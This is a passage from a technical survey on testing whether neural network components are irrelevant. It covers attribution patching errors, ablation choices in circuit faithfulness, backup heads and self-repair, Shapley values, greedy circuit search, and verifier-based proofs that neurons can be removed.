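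The other common failure is cancellation. Say a neuron pushes the output up by 10 directly and down by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 11%, the estimate is 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, a hundred times too small. In the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia, Kramár and colleagues looked at three neurons that attribution patching had badly underrated. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, against a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. (The third had no direct effect, so this explanation doesn't obviously cover it.)

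Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. To reduce cancellation, it also repeats the estimate once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that AtP\* can still miss components, so they add a diagnostic.

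The diagnostic starts from the hypothesis that some low-ranked component has an effect of at least $\theta$, rather than the usual hypothesis of no effect. The researcher patches many random groups of components and compares the groups that contain a given component with those that don't. If the data rule out an effect of size $\theta$ for every low-ranked component, the researcher lowers $\theta$ and tries again. The result is a statement of the form "with 99% confidence, no component we dismissed has an effect above $\theta$ on these prompts", which is more useful than a list of low scores. The method assumes that the effects of the components in a group roughly add up, and backup components violate that assumption.

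Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, report a case where attribution patching made a relevant component look irrelevant. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 helps detect repeated names in the Mary-and-John task. Exact patching ranks it 7th among the model's heads. Attribution patching understates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would have discarded it.

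They argue that repairs like recomputing the attention weights are incomplete, because most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Their correction adds a term for the curvature of that response, and it moves the head up to 12th place. They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, flagging every score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it meant flagging 40% of all components. An estimate of exactly zero always gets flagged, which is sensible because a component that affects the behavior can still get an estimate of zero. The correction doesn't always help much. On a factual recall task in Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the error for the five most important heads only from 61% to 57%.

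EAP-IG, one of the methods that Li and Subramani used, handles the flat spots differently. It estimates the effects of connections between components by averaging gradients from several points between the contrast input and the original, instead of using just one. For the made-up head, some of those points would fall on the steep part of the curve. Averaging over enough points along a single component's own path would give the exact effect, but Zhang and Wang estimate that doing this for every head takes about 25 GPU-days per task in an 8-billion-parameter model. EAP-IG saves time by moving all the connections together, so a score near zero is still only an estimate for any one of them.

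### How ablation choices change a circuit's score

Circuit researchers mostly test many components for irrelevance at once, by replacing everything outside a circuit and measuring how well the circuit reproduces the model's behavior. This measure, called faithfulness, depends heavily on the replacement method.

In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They also retested the Mary-and-John circuit, which had originally scored 87%. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Replacing activations at every token position, rather than only at positions outside the circuit, also lowered the score. Computing the averages from more sentences raised it. When they replaced connections at specific positions, which best matches what Wang and colleagues had proposed, the median score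 was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of replacement values is part of defining the task. Researchers should use zeros if they want the circuit to include whatever determines that the next word should be a name, and averages if they take that for granted and want only the part that picks the right name. Mismatched replacements had also made automated methods look worse than they were. Three methods had failed to recover the known circuits of two tiny compiled transformers because those circuits listed what was needed under zero ablation, while the methods used resampling or approximated it. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for both, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

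Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether the better of two circuits of the same size gets the higher faithfulness score. This matters for judging irrelevance because each circuit discards some components that the other keeps.

They used four tasks in pretrained language models, three in GPT-2 small and one in a four-layer model, and ten tasks in small models built to contain a known circuit. For every circuit they computed two numbers:

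- The *faithfulness score* measured how close the circuit's predictions came to the full model's on 100 prompts, using KL divergence. They computed it separately with resampled values, averages and zeros outside the circuit.
- The *yardstick* was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, always with resampled values outside the circuit. (In the Greater-Than task, where the model completes a range of years, they counted how often the second year was later than the first.)

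A pair counts as misranked if the faithfulness score favors the circuit that does worse on the yardstick.

Geng and colleagues first tested variants of each task's known circuit, with no search algorithm involved. They made the variants by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the circuit's components with the same number from outside it. Under resampling, the score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of variants in the four language-model tasks. Greater-Than had the lowest rate, 4.4%, but with zeros outside the circuit its rate rose to 53.4%, worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score did 25.5 percentage points worse on the yardstick. Zeros aren't always the worst choice, though. When the published Mary-and-John circuit was compared with its variants, using averages misranked 33.9% of pairs, while using zeros misranked only 3.9%.

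They then compared circuits that four automated methods had actually found. ACDC removes connections one by one using patching, EAP is attribution patching applied to connections, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. These are the results for the language-model tasks under resampling:

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
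| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

Geng and colleagues attribute the worse circuit's better score to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals changes the conditions under which the circuit works. One circuit may be less affected by the replacements than another.

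To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error appeared on both sets of prompts and led to a loss of at least half a point. For each pair, they restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model, left both circuits unchanged, and checked whether the better circuit now ranked higher. They tried up to 50 random choices of signals per pair and counted a success only if it carried over to the second set of prompts. The ranking flipped in 96 of 100 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

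The metric used to compare the circuits is itself based on ablation, which limits what these numbers can establish. The "better" circuit matches the model's answers more often *when everything outside the circuit is resampled*, but it may not be closer to what the model does without intervention. The jump to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling give different results about which components can be removed, but it doesn't establish that the resampling results are correct.

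The rates of 13.2% to 24.4% call for caution for a different reason. There the score and the measure it is checked against use the same kind of replacement, so their disagreement must come from comparing whole distributions instead of answers, or from using different prompts. The average losses are also small, since one point is about one prompt in 100. Geng and colleagues note that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses, and that restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't have computed.

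Even so, the result undermines inferring irrelevance from a high faithfulness score. One circuit can score higher than another because zeroed activations disrupt it less, and the components it excludes may include some that the other circuit correctly retains.

### The case for ablation

Defenders of ablation can reply that most of these problems arise when it is used to show that a component is irrelevant, which it is poorly suited to do. Ablation is very good at finding components that matter, since one large effect is enough to identify them.

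Fast approximations to patching are also good at finding important components. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads that exact patching ranked as most important, missing only head 11 in layer 4. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching beat every other fast method they tried. It was only somewhat less effective on pairs of unrelated text snippets than on closely matched prompts. If it overrates a component, exact patching of the top candidates reveals the mistake with little extra compute. All of this works on models with billions of parameters.

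Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation against the objection that it puts the model into unnatural states. They argue that an unnatural state should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so the usual error is to keep a component that could have been removed. Keeping too much is also the harmless error in program slicing. They also removed the circuits they had found and confirmed that performance on the task collapsed.

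This is a convincing case for using ablation to screen a model, but a weaker case for declaring components irrelevant. Exact patching starts at the top of the ranking, where it catches components that the shortcut overrated. The components that the shortcut underrated are further down, and checking all of them would take as much computation as not using the shortcut. Gao and colleagues' argument also has limits. It covers damage from strange replacement values, but the massive activations seemed irrelevant under mean ablation because the replacement worked too well. And in Geng and colleagues' comparisons, unnatural signals changed which circuit scored highest as well as lowering the scores.

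### Reporting a null result

A null result is worth most when readers can see what the test would have missed. Besides the claim itself, a careful report should give:

- the prompts and contrast prompts, how many there were, and what each pair has in common;
- the result for zeros and for values from varied, unrelated inputs, along with the average if the researcher used one;
- the direction of patching, and whether any other components were missing at the time;
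- the change in the full distribution over next tokens as well as in the model's final choice, with normalization free to respond;
- the average size of the effect, the largest effect on any prompt, and the prompt that produced it;
- the results of the same test on random components and on one that is known to matter;
- for gradient scores, how many low-scoring components the researcher patched exactly, and an upper bound on the effects that the rest could have.

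If two replacements give different results, the report should state both. For example, the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B can safely be replaced with a constant, but deleting them breaks the model. An engineer who reads both results will know not to delete them.

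## Backups, cancellation and removing several components together

Testing 50 heads one at a time shows how a model behaves with each head missing, but not how it behaves with all 50 missing. Removing the whole group may change the behavior even if removing any single head does not. The group can also be removable when removing any one of its heads alone would change the behavior.

### Two circuits to check by hand

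Suppose a model outputs "$a$ OR $b$", where the components $a$ and $b$ each copy the same input $x$, which is 0 or 1. Removing a component means setting it to 0. Without $a$, the output is 0 OR $x$, which is still $x$, and the same holds without $b$. If both are removed, the output is always 0, which is wrong whenever $x$ is 1.

These results depend on the replacement value. Setting $b$ to 0 hides its effect, but if $x$ is 0 and a researcher sets $b$ to 1, its value on the other input, the output changes from 0 to 1.

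Cancellation produces the opposite pattern. Hadad and colleagues give an example that combines six nodes by XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of the nodes are 1. Two nodes with equal values therefore cancel. There are two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Node $v_1$ copies the second input, while $v_2$ and $v_3$ both copy the first. Nodes $v_4$ and $v_5$ each compute the XOR of the two inputs, and $v_6$ computes the XOR of the second input with itself, which is always 0.

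Since $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, the output is $x_2$. Setting nodes to 0 gives:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | All six nodes | Without $v_2$ | Without $v_4$ | Without $v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing $v_3$ has the same effect as removing $v_2$, and removing $v_5$ has the same effect as removing $v_4$. Removing any one of the four nodes alone therefore changes the output on two of the four inputs, but removing all four together does not change it on any.

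Someone who tested components only one at a time would keep these four nodes, which is unnecessary but safe. In the OR circuit, the same person would make the mistake of false irrelevance, deleting both components and breaking the model.

### Evidence from language models

The best-known backups are in the Mary-and-John circuit. Wang and colleagues found three "name-mover" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. To check for others, they knocked out all three at once. The gap between the model's scores for the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads did the copying instead. They labeled the eight most influential of these "backup name movers".

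In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on their own prompts. Removing the three name movers reduced the gap from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs shrank the gap by a further 0.57. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

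The same thing happens in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and compared the fall in the top token's score with the fall if no later layer had responded. The response was strongest when the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, where later layers restored about 70% of the loss.

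Part of this came from a later attention layer contributing more, as a backup would. The rest came from late MLP blocks that normally lower the top token's score and now lowered it less, a form of cancellation. Wang and colleagues had guessed that models develop backups because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. The study covers one model and one kind of prompt, and it ablated whole layers, so it doesn't show how often a single head has a backup.

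Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads in several model families, using text from the models' training data. Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, and they call this compensation self-repair. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the model did better without the head.

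Some of this repair comes from the final normalization rather than from backup components. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, which reduces the normalization divisor and so enlarges every remaining contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

Rushing and Nanda also argue that self-repair is less of a problem for circuit research than it seems. A few components have far larger effects than the rest, so they still stand out when later layers repair part of the damage from removing them. But the components at risk of being wrongly declared irrelevant are the borderline ones and those whose removal the model repairs completely. They acknowledge both cases.

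A backup component may also have its own function in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda found cases in more general text where the backup name movers copy names even when no other component has been removed. Deleting them because they seem to do nothing on Mary-and-John sentences could therefore impair the model on other text.

### Dormant backups or counterweights

Researchers disagree about what happens when a model repairs itself. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become active when the main components fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that some components always push against a main component, in proportion to its signal, and that removing the main component only ends this opposition, without activating anything.

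To tell these accounts apart, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They then set those neurons to different strengths $\lambda$, where 1 is normal, 0 is neutral between true and false, and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. If a later component $r$ switched on only after the signal was lost, its contribution to the verdict would stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions mostly followed a straight line:

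$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68, which makes them counterweights. In the Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested fit the law, and all seven were counterweights.

The true-or-false experiments cover one task at one token position, and the researchers chose components whose outputs favor or suppress words about truth. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both kinds of response can occur in one model. As it removed ten retrieval heads one by one from a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the backup heads' response grew, and the heads that normally suppress copying almost completely stopped doing so.

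Both accounts lead to the same precaution for an irrelevance claim. Suppose a counterweight has $\text{own}_r = 0.3$ and $\gamma_r = -0.3$. It contributes nothing when the main signal is normal and 0.3 when the signal is neutral. Removing it from the intact model would have no effect, even though its response is exactly linear.

Gong and colleagues prove that this problem can defeat any score computed from the intact model. They construct a backup and a useless component with identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects, so nothing measured on either of them in the intact model can distinguish them. Only removing the main components reveals the difference. Their method therefore measures each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen set $S$ already gone, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows:

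$$\text{growth}_u = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

With the three name movers as $S$, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, where chance is 50%. The rate was 60% when ranking by ordinary single ablation and 67% with the best intact-model method. But the researcher has to know what to put in $S$. When Gong and colleagues used other trios of heads that did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%. The method was also much less precise outside this circuit. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, the average rank correlation between growth and a direct measure of repair was only 0.12.

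### Relevance as membership of a minimal sufficient set

A definition of relevance from logic takes every combination into account. Huang and Marques-Silva apply it to a classifier's input features in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). A set of features is *sufficient* for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is *minimal* if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

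A set of components is sufficient if keeping it and replacing everything else leaves the behavior within tolerance on every input in the domain. In the OR circuit, with zeros as replacements, the minimal sufficient sets are $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$, so both components are relevant. The XOR circuit has five minimal sufficient sets: $\{v_1\}$ and the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$, so every node except $v_6$ is relevant.

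A published circuit is usually just one sufficient set, so a component outside it may still be relevant. For example, the circuits $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ are both faithful, but deleting every component that either one omits would delete the whole model.

Fixing more input features never undoes a guarantee, but adding a component to a sufficient set can make the set insufficient. Take three nodes with values $x$, $y$ and $y$, combined by XOR. The only minimal sufficient set is the first node, so both $y$ nodes are irrelevant under the definition. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, but deleting just one changes it whenever $y$ is 1.

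### The dispute over Shapley values

Shapley values are another way to account for combinations. Imagine adding features to a set one at a time in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in some measure $\phi$ when that feature joins:

$$\text{Sv}(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[\phi(S \cup \{i\}) - \phi(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features. The usual choice of $\phi(S)$ is the classifier's average output over all inputs that match the current one on the features in $S$. The same idea applies to components, and Neuron Shapley uses it to rank neurons. It is useful in the OR circuit, where $a$ and $b$ each score one half if $\phi$ is 1 for sufficient sets and 0 for others, although removing either one alone has no effect.

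Huang and Marques-Silva show that the usual version can give an irrelevant feature a score above zero and a relevant feature a score of zero. One of their classifiers has four binary inputs. If $x_3$ is 0, it outputs $x_1$ AND $x_2$. If $x_3$ is 1, it outputs $x_1$ when $x_4$ is 0 and $x_2$ when $x_4$ is 1. On the input (0, 0, 1, 1), the output is 0.

Fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 0 guarantees that output, and so does fixing $x_2$ at 0 and $x_4$ at 1. These are the only minimal sufficient sets, so $x_3$ is irrelevant and $x_4$ is relevant. But the Shapley value of $x_3$ is 0.083 and that of $x_4$ is exactly 0.

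Feature $x_3$ gets a positive score because learning that it is 1 raises the average output, from 3/8 to 1/2 if we know nothing else. Feature $x_4$ gets zero because its effects cancel. Learning that $x_4$ is 1 raises the average from 1/8 to 1/4 if we already know that $x_1$ is 0, but lowers it from 1/8 to 0 if we already know that $x_2$ is 0. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such classifiers exist for every even number of features from four upward.

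Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the problem is $\phi$, which measures an average over inputs, while relevance is about guarantees. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, defines a function that is 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. Using this function as $\phi$ in the example gives scores of 1/6, 2/3, 0 and 1/6, so $x_3$ now scores zero and $x_4$ doesn't.

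This works in general for input features. Adding a feature can change the function from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0, so effects can't cancel. A feature in a minimal sufficient set gets a positive score because adding it to the rest of the set causes that change. A feature that is in no such set never causes the change, so its score is zero.

The reply therefore supports using Shapley values as a mathematical tool, but not the scores people usually compute. Its approach also takes more computation. The earlier paper argues that, unless P = NP, no fast method can compute scores that respect relevance, even for a class of classifiers where the usual Shapley values are easy to compute. A score of zero from an averaging version shows only that a feature's effects balance out, which doesn't justify removing anything.

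### Greedy removal and four grades of minimality

Most circuit searches delete components rather than score combinations. The simplest is greedy removal. It starts from the full model, tries each component in turn, and deletes it if what remains is still faithful. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of result, which the XOR circuit illustrates:

| Grade | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
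|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one component breaks it | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ |

Higher grades of minimality take more tests. With $n$ components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about $\log n$ tests of faithfulness. One greedy pass takes $n$ tests. Repeating the passes until no more components can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but may take about $n^2$ tests.

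Greedy removal on the XOR circuit deletes only $v_6$, however many passes it makes, because deleting any one of the other five nodes changes the output. It never reaches $\{v_1\}$, which would require deleting at least two nodes in the same step.

Greedy removal can't get stuck like this if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it. Suppose greedy removal finished with a circuit $C$, but a smaller circuit $C'$ inside $C$ was also faithful. Some component $i$ is in $C$ but not in $C'$. When the search tried to delete $i$, the rest of $C$ was still present, including all of $C'$. By monotonicity, the model without $i$ was faithful, so the search would have deleted $i$. This contradicts $i$ being in $C$. Under monotonicity, one greedy pass therefore always gives a subset-minimal circuit.

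Ordinary faithfulness tests aren't monotonic. In the XOR circuit, $\{v_1\}$ is faithful but $\{v_1, v_2\}$ isn't. The same can happen in a real model. In Wang and colleagues' results, the 26-head circuit differed from the full model by 0.46 in its average score gap, while a simpler circuit, without the backups or the heads that lower the right name's score, differed by 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.2, the smaller circuit would pass and the larger one would fail.

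Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test, which they ran on their image models, is monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes will still pass if removed components are restored. To pass, the circuit must match the model on every input in the domain, and must keep matching it when the removed components take any values they could have on those inputs, in any combination. Roughly, the result holds because a restored component takes a value that the test already covered.

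This test allows no risky deletions in either of the two small circuits. In the XOR circuit, $v_2$ might be 1 while $v_3$ is 0, so the nodes that previously cancelled must all stay, and only $v_6$ can go. In the OR circuit, setting $b$ to 1 when $x$ is 0 changes the output, so $b$ must stay, and so must $a$. The resulting circuits are larger than those zero ablation would give, as expected from an over-approximation.

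Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest faithful circuit. To find the smallest, Hadad and colleagues look for *blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal breaks the model. Any faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. The smallest set that does so is a minimum hitting set, and if faithfulness is monotonic, it is also a smallest faithful circuit. In the OR circuit, when zeros replace the removed components, the only blocking set is $\{a, b\}$, so the minimum hitting sets are $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$.

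In practice, their algorithm tests each component alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on, computing a hitting set after each round. If that set is faithful, it is the smallest possible circuit; otherwise, its size is a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. The number of groups grows quickly. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. The name movers and backups together number eleven, and there are about $10^{16}$ groups of that size, too many to test.

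### An order for testing

A researcher can't test every combination of components and so has to choose among them. A sensible order is to test single components first, use the results to look for groups, and finish by testing the exact removal proposed.

1. **Single components.** Remove each candidate alone and record whether the score rises or falls. A component whose removal *improves* the score may be a counterweight, so it isn't irrelevant. Keep any component with an effect above the tolerance, unless there is reason to think that others cancel it.

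2. **Pairs within suspected groups.** Put components together if they do similar work, such as copying names, or if one's effect grows when another is missing. For the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the name movers, the growth ranking takes 284 evaluations. Then compare each pair's joint effect with the sum of the two separate effects. In the OR circuit with $x = 1$, the separate effects are 0 and the joint effect is 1. Pairs can't expose a function that three components share, because one always remains, so remove each suspected group as a whole too.

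3. **The whole proposed removal.** Delete everything on the list at once, using the replacement values that the final model will have. If the behavior changes, restore half the list and test again, and continue until the group responsible is small enough to study.

Testing random combinations of components can miss failures that a deliberate search finds. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The differences were small when they removed random groups of heads or whole classes of heads. When they chose heads one by one to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score gap.

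If removing all the listed components together passes the test, the result applies only to that exact list. For example, after a test clears $v_2$ to $v_5$ in the XOR circuit for removal together, restoring $v_3$ as a precaution will break a model that worked without it.

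## Proving that a component can be removed

Unlike ablation, programs called neural network verifiers can cover a continuous domain. They calculate limits on each neuron's value that hold for every input in the domain. Engineers mostly use them to show that no small change to an image can change a classifier's answer, but the same calculation can show that deleting a neuron has no effect.

### Two neurons by hand

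Most of this work concerns networks built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sum is $z = x_1 + x_2 - 2.5$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are between 0 and 1. Since $x_1 + x_2$ is at most 2, $z$ is at most −0.5 and the neuron always outputs 0. Deleting it doesn't change the network's output for any input in the domain. This stays true if someone removes other components too, as long as $x_1$ and $x_2$ remain between 0 and 1.

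The method used here, interval arithmetic, calculates each neuron's lowest and highest possible values from the ranges of the neurons that feed into it. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) explains that methods of this kind are sound because each step keeps every result that its inputs allow. A calculated range can therefore be too wide, but never too narrow.

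Now let $a$ and $b$ both be copies of an input $x$ between 0 and 1, and let a neuron have the sum $z = a - b - 0.5$. The copies cancel, so $z$ is always −0.5 and this neuron is useless too. But interval arithmetic treats the ranges of $a$ and $b$ separately, as if $a$ could be 1 while $b$ is 0, so it puts $z$ between −1.5 and 0.5. Because that range includes positive values, the verifier returns "unknown" and the neuron has to stay.

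Linear bounds solve this by recording how each neuron depends on others. Here the bounds would be $a \le x$ and $b \ge x$. Substituting them gives $z \le x - x - 0.5 = -0.5$, which proves the neuron is inactive.

Both analyses are sound. The less precise one keeps a neuron that does nothing, while the more precise one needs more computation and memory because it stores the relationships between neurons.

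Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, use the same weakness to build hard test cases. One of their designs subtracts $\text{ReLU}(s + c)$ from $\text{ReLU}(s + b)$, where $b$ is larger than $c$. The result can't be negative because both neurons share $s$. If $s$ is between −1 and 1, $b$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0, the true range is 0 to 0.5, but treating the neurons separately gives a range of −1 to 1.5. These errors add up when a network contains many such pairs.

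### Linear bounds and exact solvers

A ReLU bends at zero, so no straight line matches it on both sides. If its input $u$ can be either positive or negative, a verifier bounds the ReLU between lines. For example, $\text{ReLU}(u)$ is at least $\lambda u$ for any slope $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

The choice of slope can decide whether a proof succeeds. Take a neuron with the sum

$$z = x - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5) - 0.75$$

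where $x$ is between 0 and 1. Its true maximum is −0.25, at $x = 0.5$, so it never activates. Replacing the inner ReLU with its lower bound gives

$$z \le (1 - 2\lambda)\,x + \lambda - 0.75$$

With $\lambda = 0$ or $\lambda = 1$, this allows $z$ to reach 0.25, so the proof fails. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the terms in $x$ disappear and the bound is −0.25, so the proof succeeds.

We can also prove it by splitting the problem at the bend, $x = 0.5$. If $x$ is at most 0.5, the inner ReLU is 0 and $z = x - 0.75$. If $x$ is at least 0.5, then $z = 0.25 - x$. In both cases, $z$ is at most −0.25.

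*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines these two ideas, took first place. It passes linear bounds through the network, adjusts them by gradient ascent, and splits the problem into cases, a method known as branch and bound, when the bounds are still too loose. It is fast because most of this runs on graphics processors.

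For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming, which describes each ReLU exactly. Let $y$ be a neuron's sum, $r$ its output, $s$ the amount by which $y$ falls below zero, and $t$ a switch that is either 0 or 1. The constants $M$ and $\mu$ are the largest values that $r$ and $s$ can take. The constraints are

$$y = r - s, \qquad 0 \le r \le M t, \qquad 0 \le s \le \mu (1 - t)$$

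If $t$ is 1, $s$ must be 0 and the output equals the sum. If $t$ is 0, the output must be 0 and the sum can't be positive. To check a neuron, a solver maximizes its $y$ subject to these constraints on all the neurons before it. If the maximum is zero or less, the neuron never activates.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as complete if it reports every true property. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, as the neuron with two copies of $x$ shows. Mixed-integer programming can in principle be both sound and complete, but the number of on-off patterns can double with every undecided neuron, so a solver may run out of time.

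### Exact compression

A neuron is stable if it is always off or always on over the whole domain. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) used this property in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* to shrink networks without changing their output on any input in the domain. Their solver often didn't have to find a neuron's exact maximum, because any proven upper bound below zero shows that the neuron is always off, and a single input that activates it shows that it isn't.

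An engineer can delete an always-off neuron without changing anything else, but deleting an always-on neuron can require changes to the next layer. An always-on neuron's output equals its sum, so it acts as a linear function, and sometimes the outputs of other neurons can replace it. Suppose one always-on neuron computes $x + 1$ and another in the same layer computes $2x + 5$. The second equals twice the first plus 3, so an engineer can delete it and adjust the next layer's weights and constants to compensate.

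The always-on neuron in this example isn't irrelevant in the sense used so far, because deleting it without changing the next layer would alter the output. Compression figures overstate how much of a network is irrelevant because they count neurons whose effect the rest of the network can be adjusted to reproduce, as well as neurons that have no effect.

How much a network can shrink depends heavily on its training. In the 2020 experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, Serra and colleagues found nothing to remove from networks trained in the ordinary way. They then added ℓ1 regularization, which penalizes large weights. For networks with two layers of 100 neurons, a mild penalty allowed 14.9% compression and raised accuracy from 98.00% to 98.14%. A penalty five times as strong allowed 30.8% compression but lowered accuracy to 97.14%.

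In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) made the search much faster by using the fact that stability is harder to prove than to refute. One input that turns the neuron on and another that leaves it off are enough to refute stability, while a proof has to show that no such pair exists.

Their method therefore starts by ruling out as many neurons as it can. It runs the training images through the network and rules out every neuron that has been both on and off. It then uses a single optimization problem to look for an input that produces as many unseen states as possible. Each input it finds rules out more neurons. When the solver proves that no input can produce an unseen state, all the remaining neurons are stable.

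On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, this method was a median of 183 times faster than their earlier one. They could remove up to 56% of the connections from networks whose regularization didn't reduce accuracy. The largest networks they studied had five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800, and larger ones mostly exceeded the three-hour limit.

Serra and colleagues also tried skipping the proof and treating every neuron that never changed state on the training images as stable. This classified 32% of the neurons in the MNIST networks and about 41% in the CIFAR-10 networks as stable. About 1.2% of those neurons in the MNIST networks and 0.6% in the CIFAR-10 networks changed state on the test images. These rates of false irrelevance are low, but they are minimums, because the test images are another finite sample of the same kind of picture.

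They also compared their method with magnitude pruning, which deletes the connections with the smallest weights. At the same level of pruning, magnitude pruning would have kept an average of 18% of the connections that the exact method removed. Some of these connections had such large weights that magnitude pruning would have reached them only after deleting 99% of the network. Even a connection with a large weight is irrelevant if the neuron it leads to never activates.

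### Four kinds of redundant neuron

Stability is a strict requirement. In *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Lahav and Katz (2021) extend it to four kinds of redundancy, which roughly match four of the meanings of "irrelevant" listed earlier. In each case, they replace a ReLU with a linear function, which often lets them merge the neuron into its neighbors.

| Kind of redundancy | What must hold on every input in the domain | Corresponding claim |
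|---|---|---|
| Phase | The neuron is always off or always on | Constant output, if always off |
| Forward | The replacement may change later neurons, but the changes cancel within a stated number of layers | Cancellation |
| Relaxed | The replacement stays within a set error of the neuron's output | Bounded change, once the error has been traced to the model's output |
| Result-preserving | The highest-scoring answer stays the same | Same decision |

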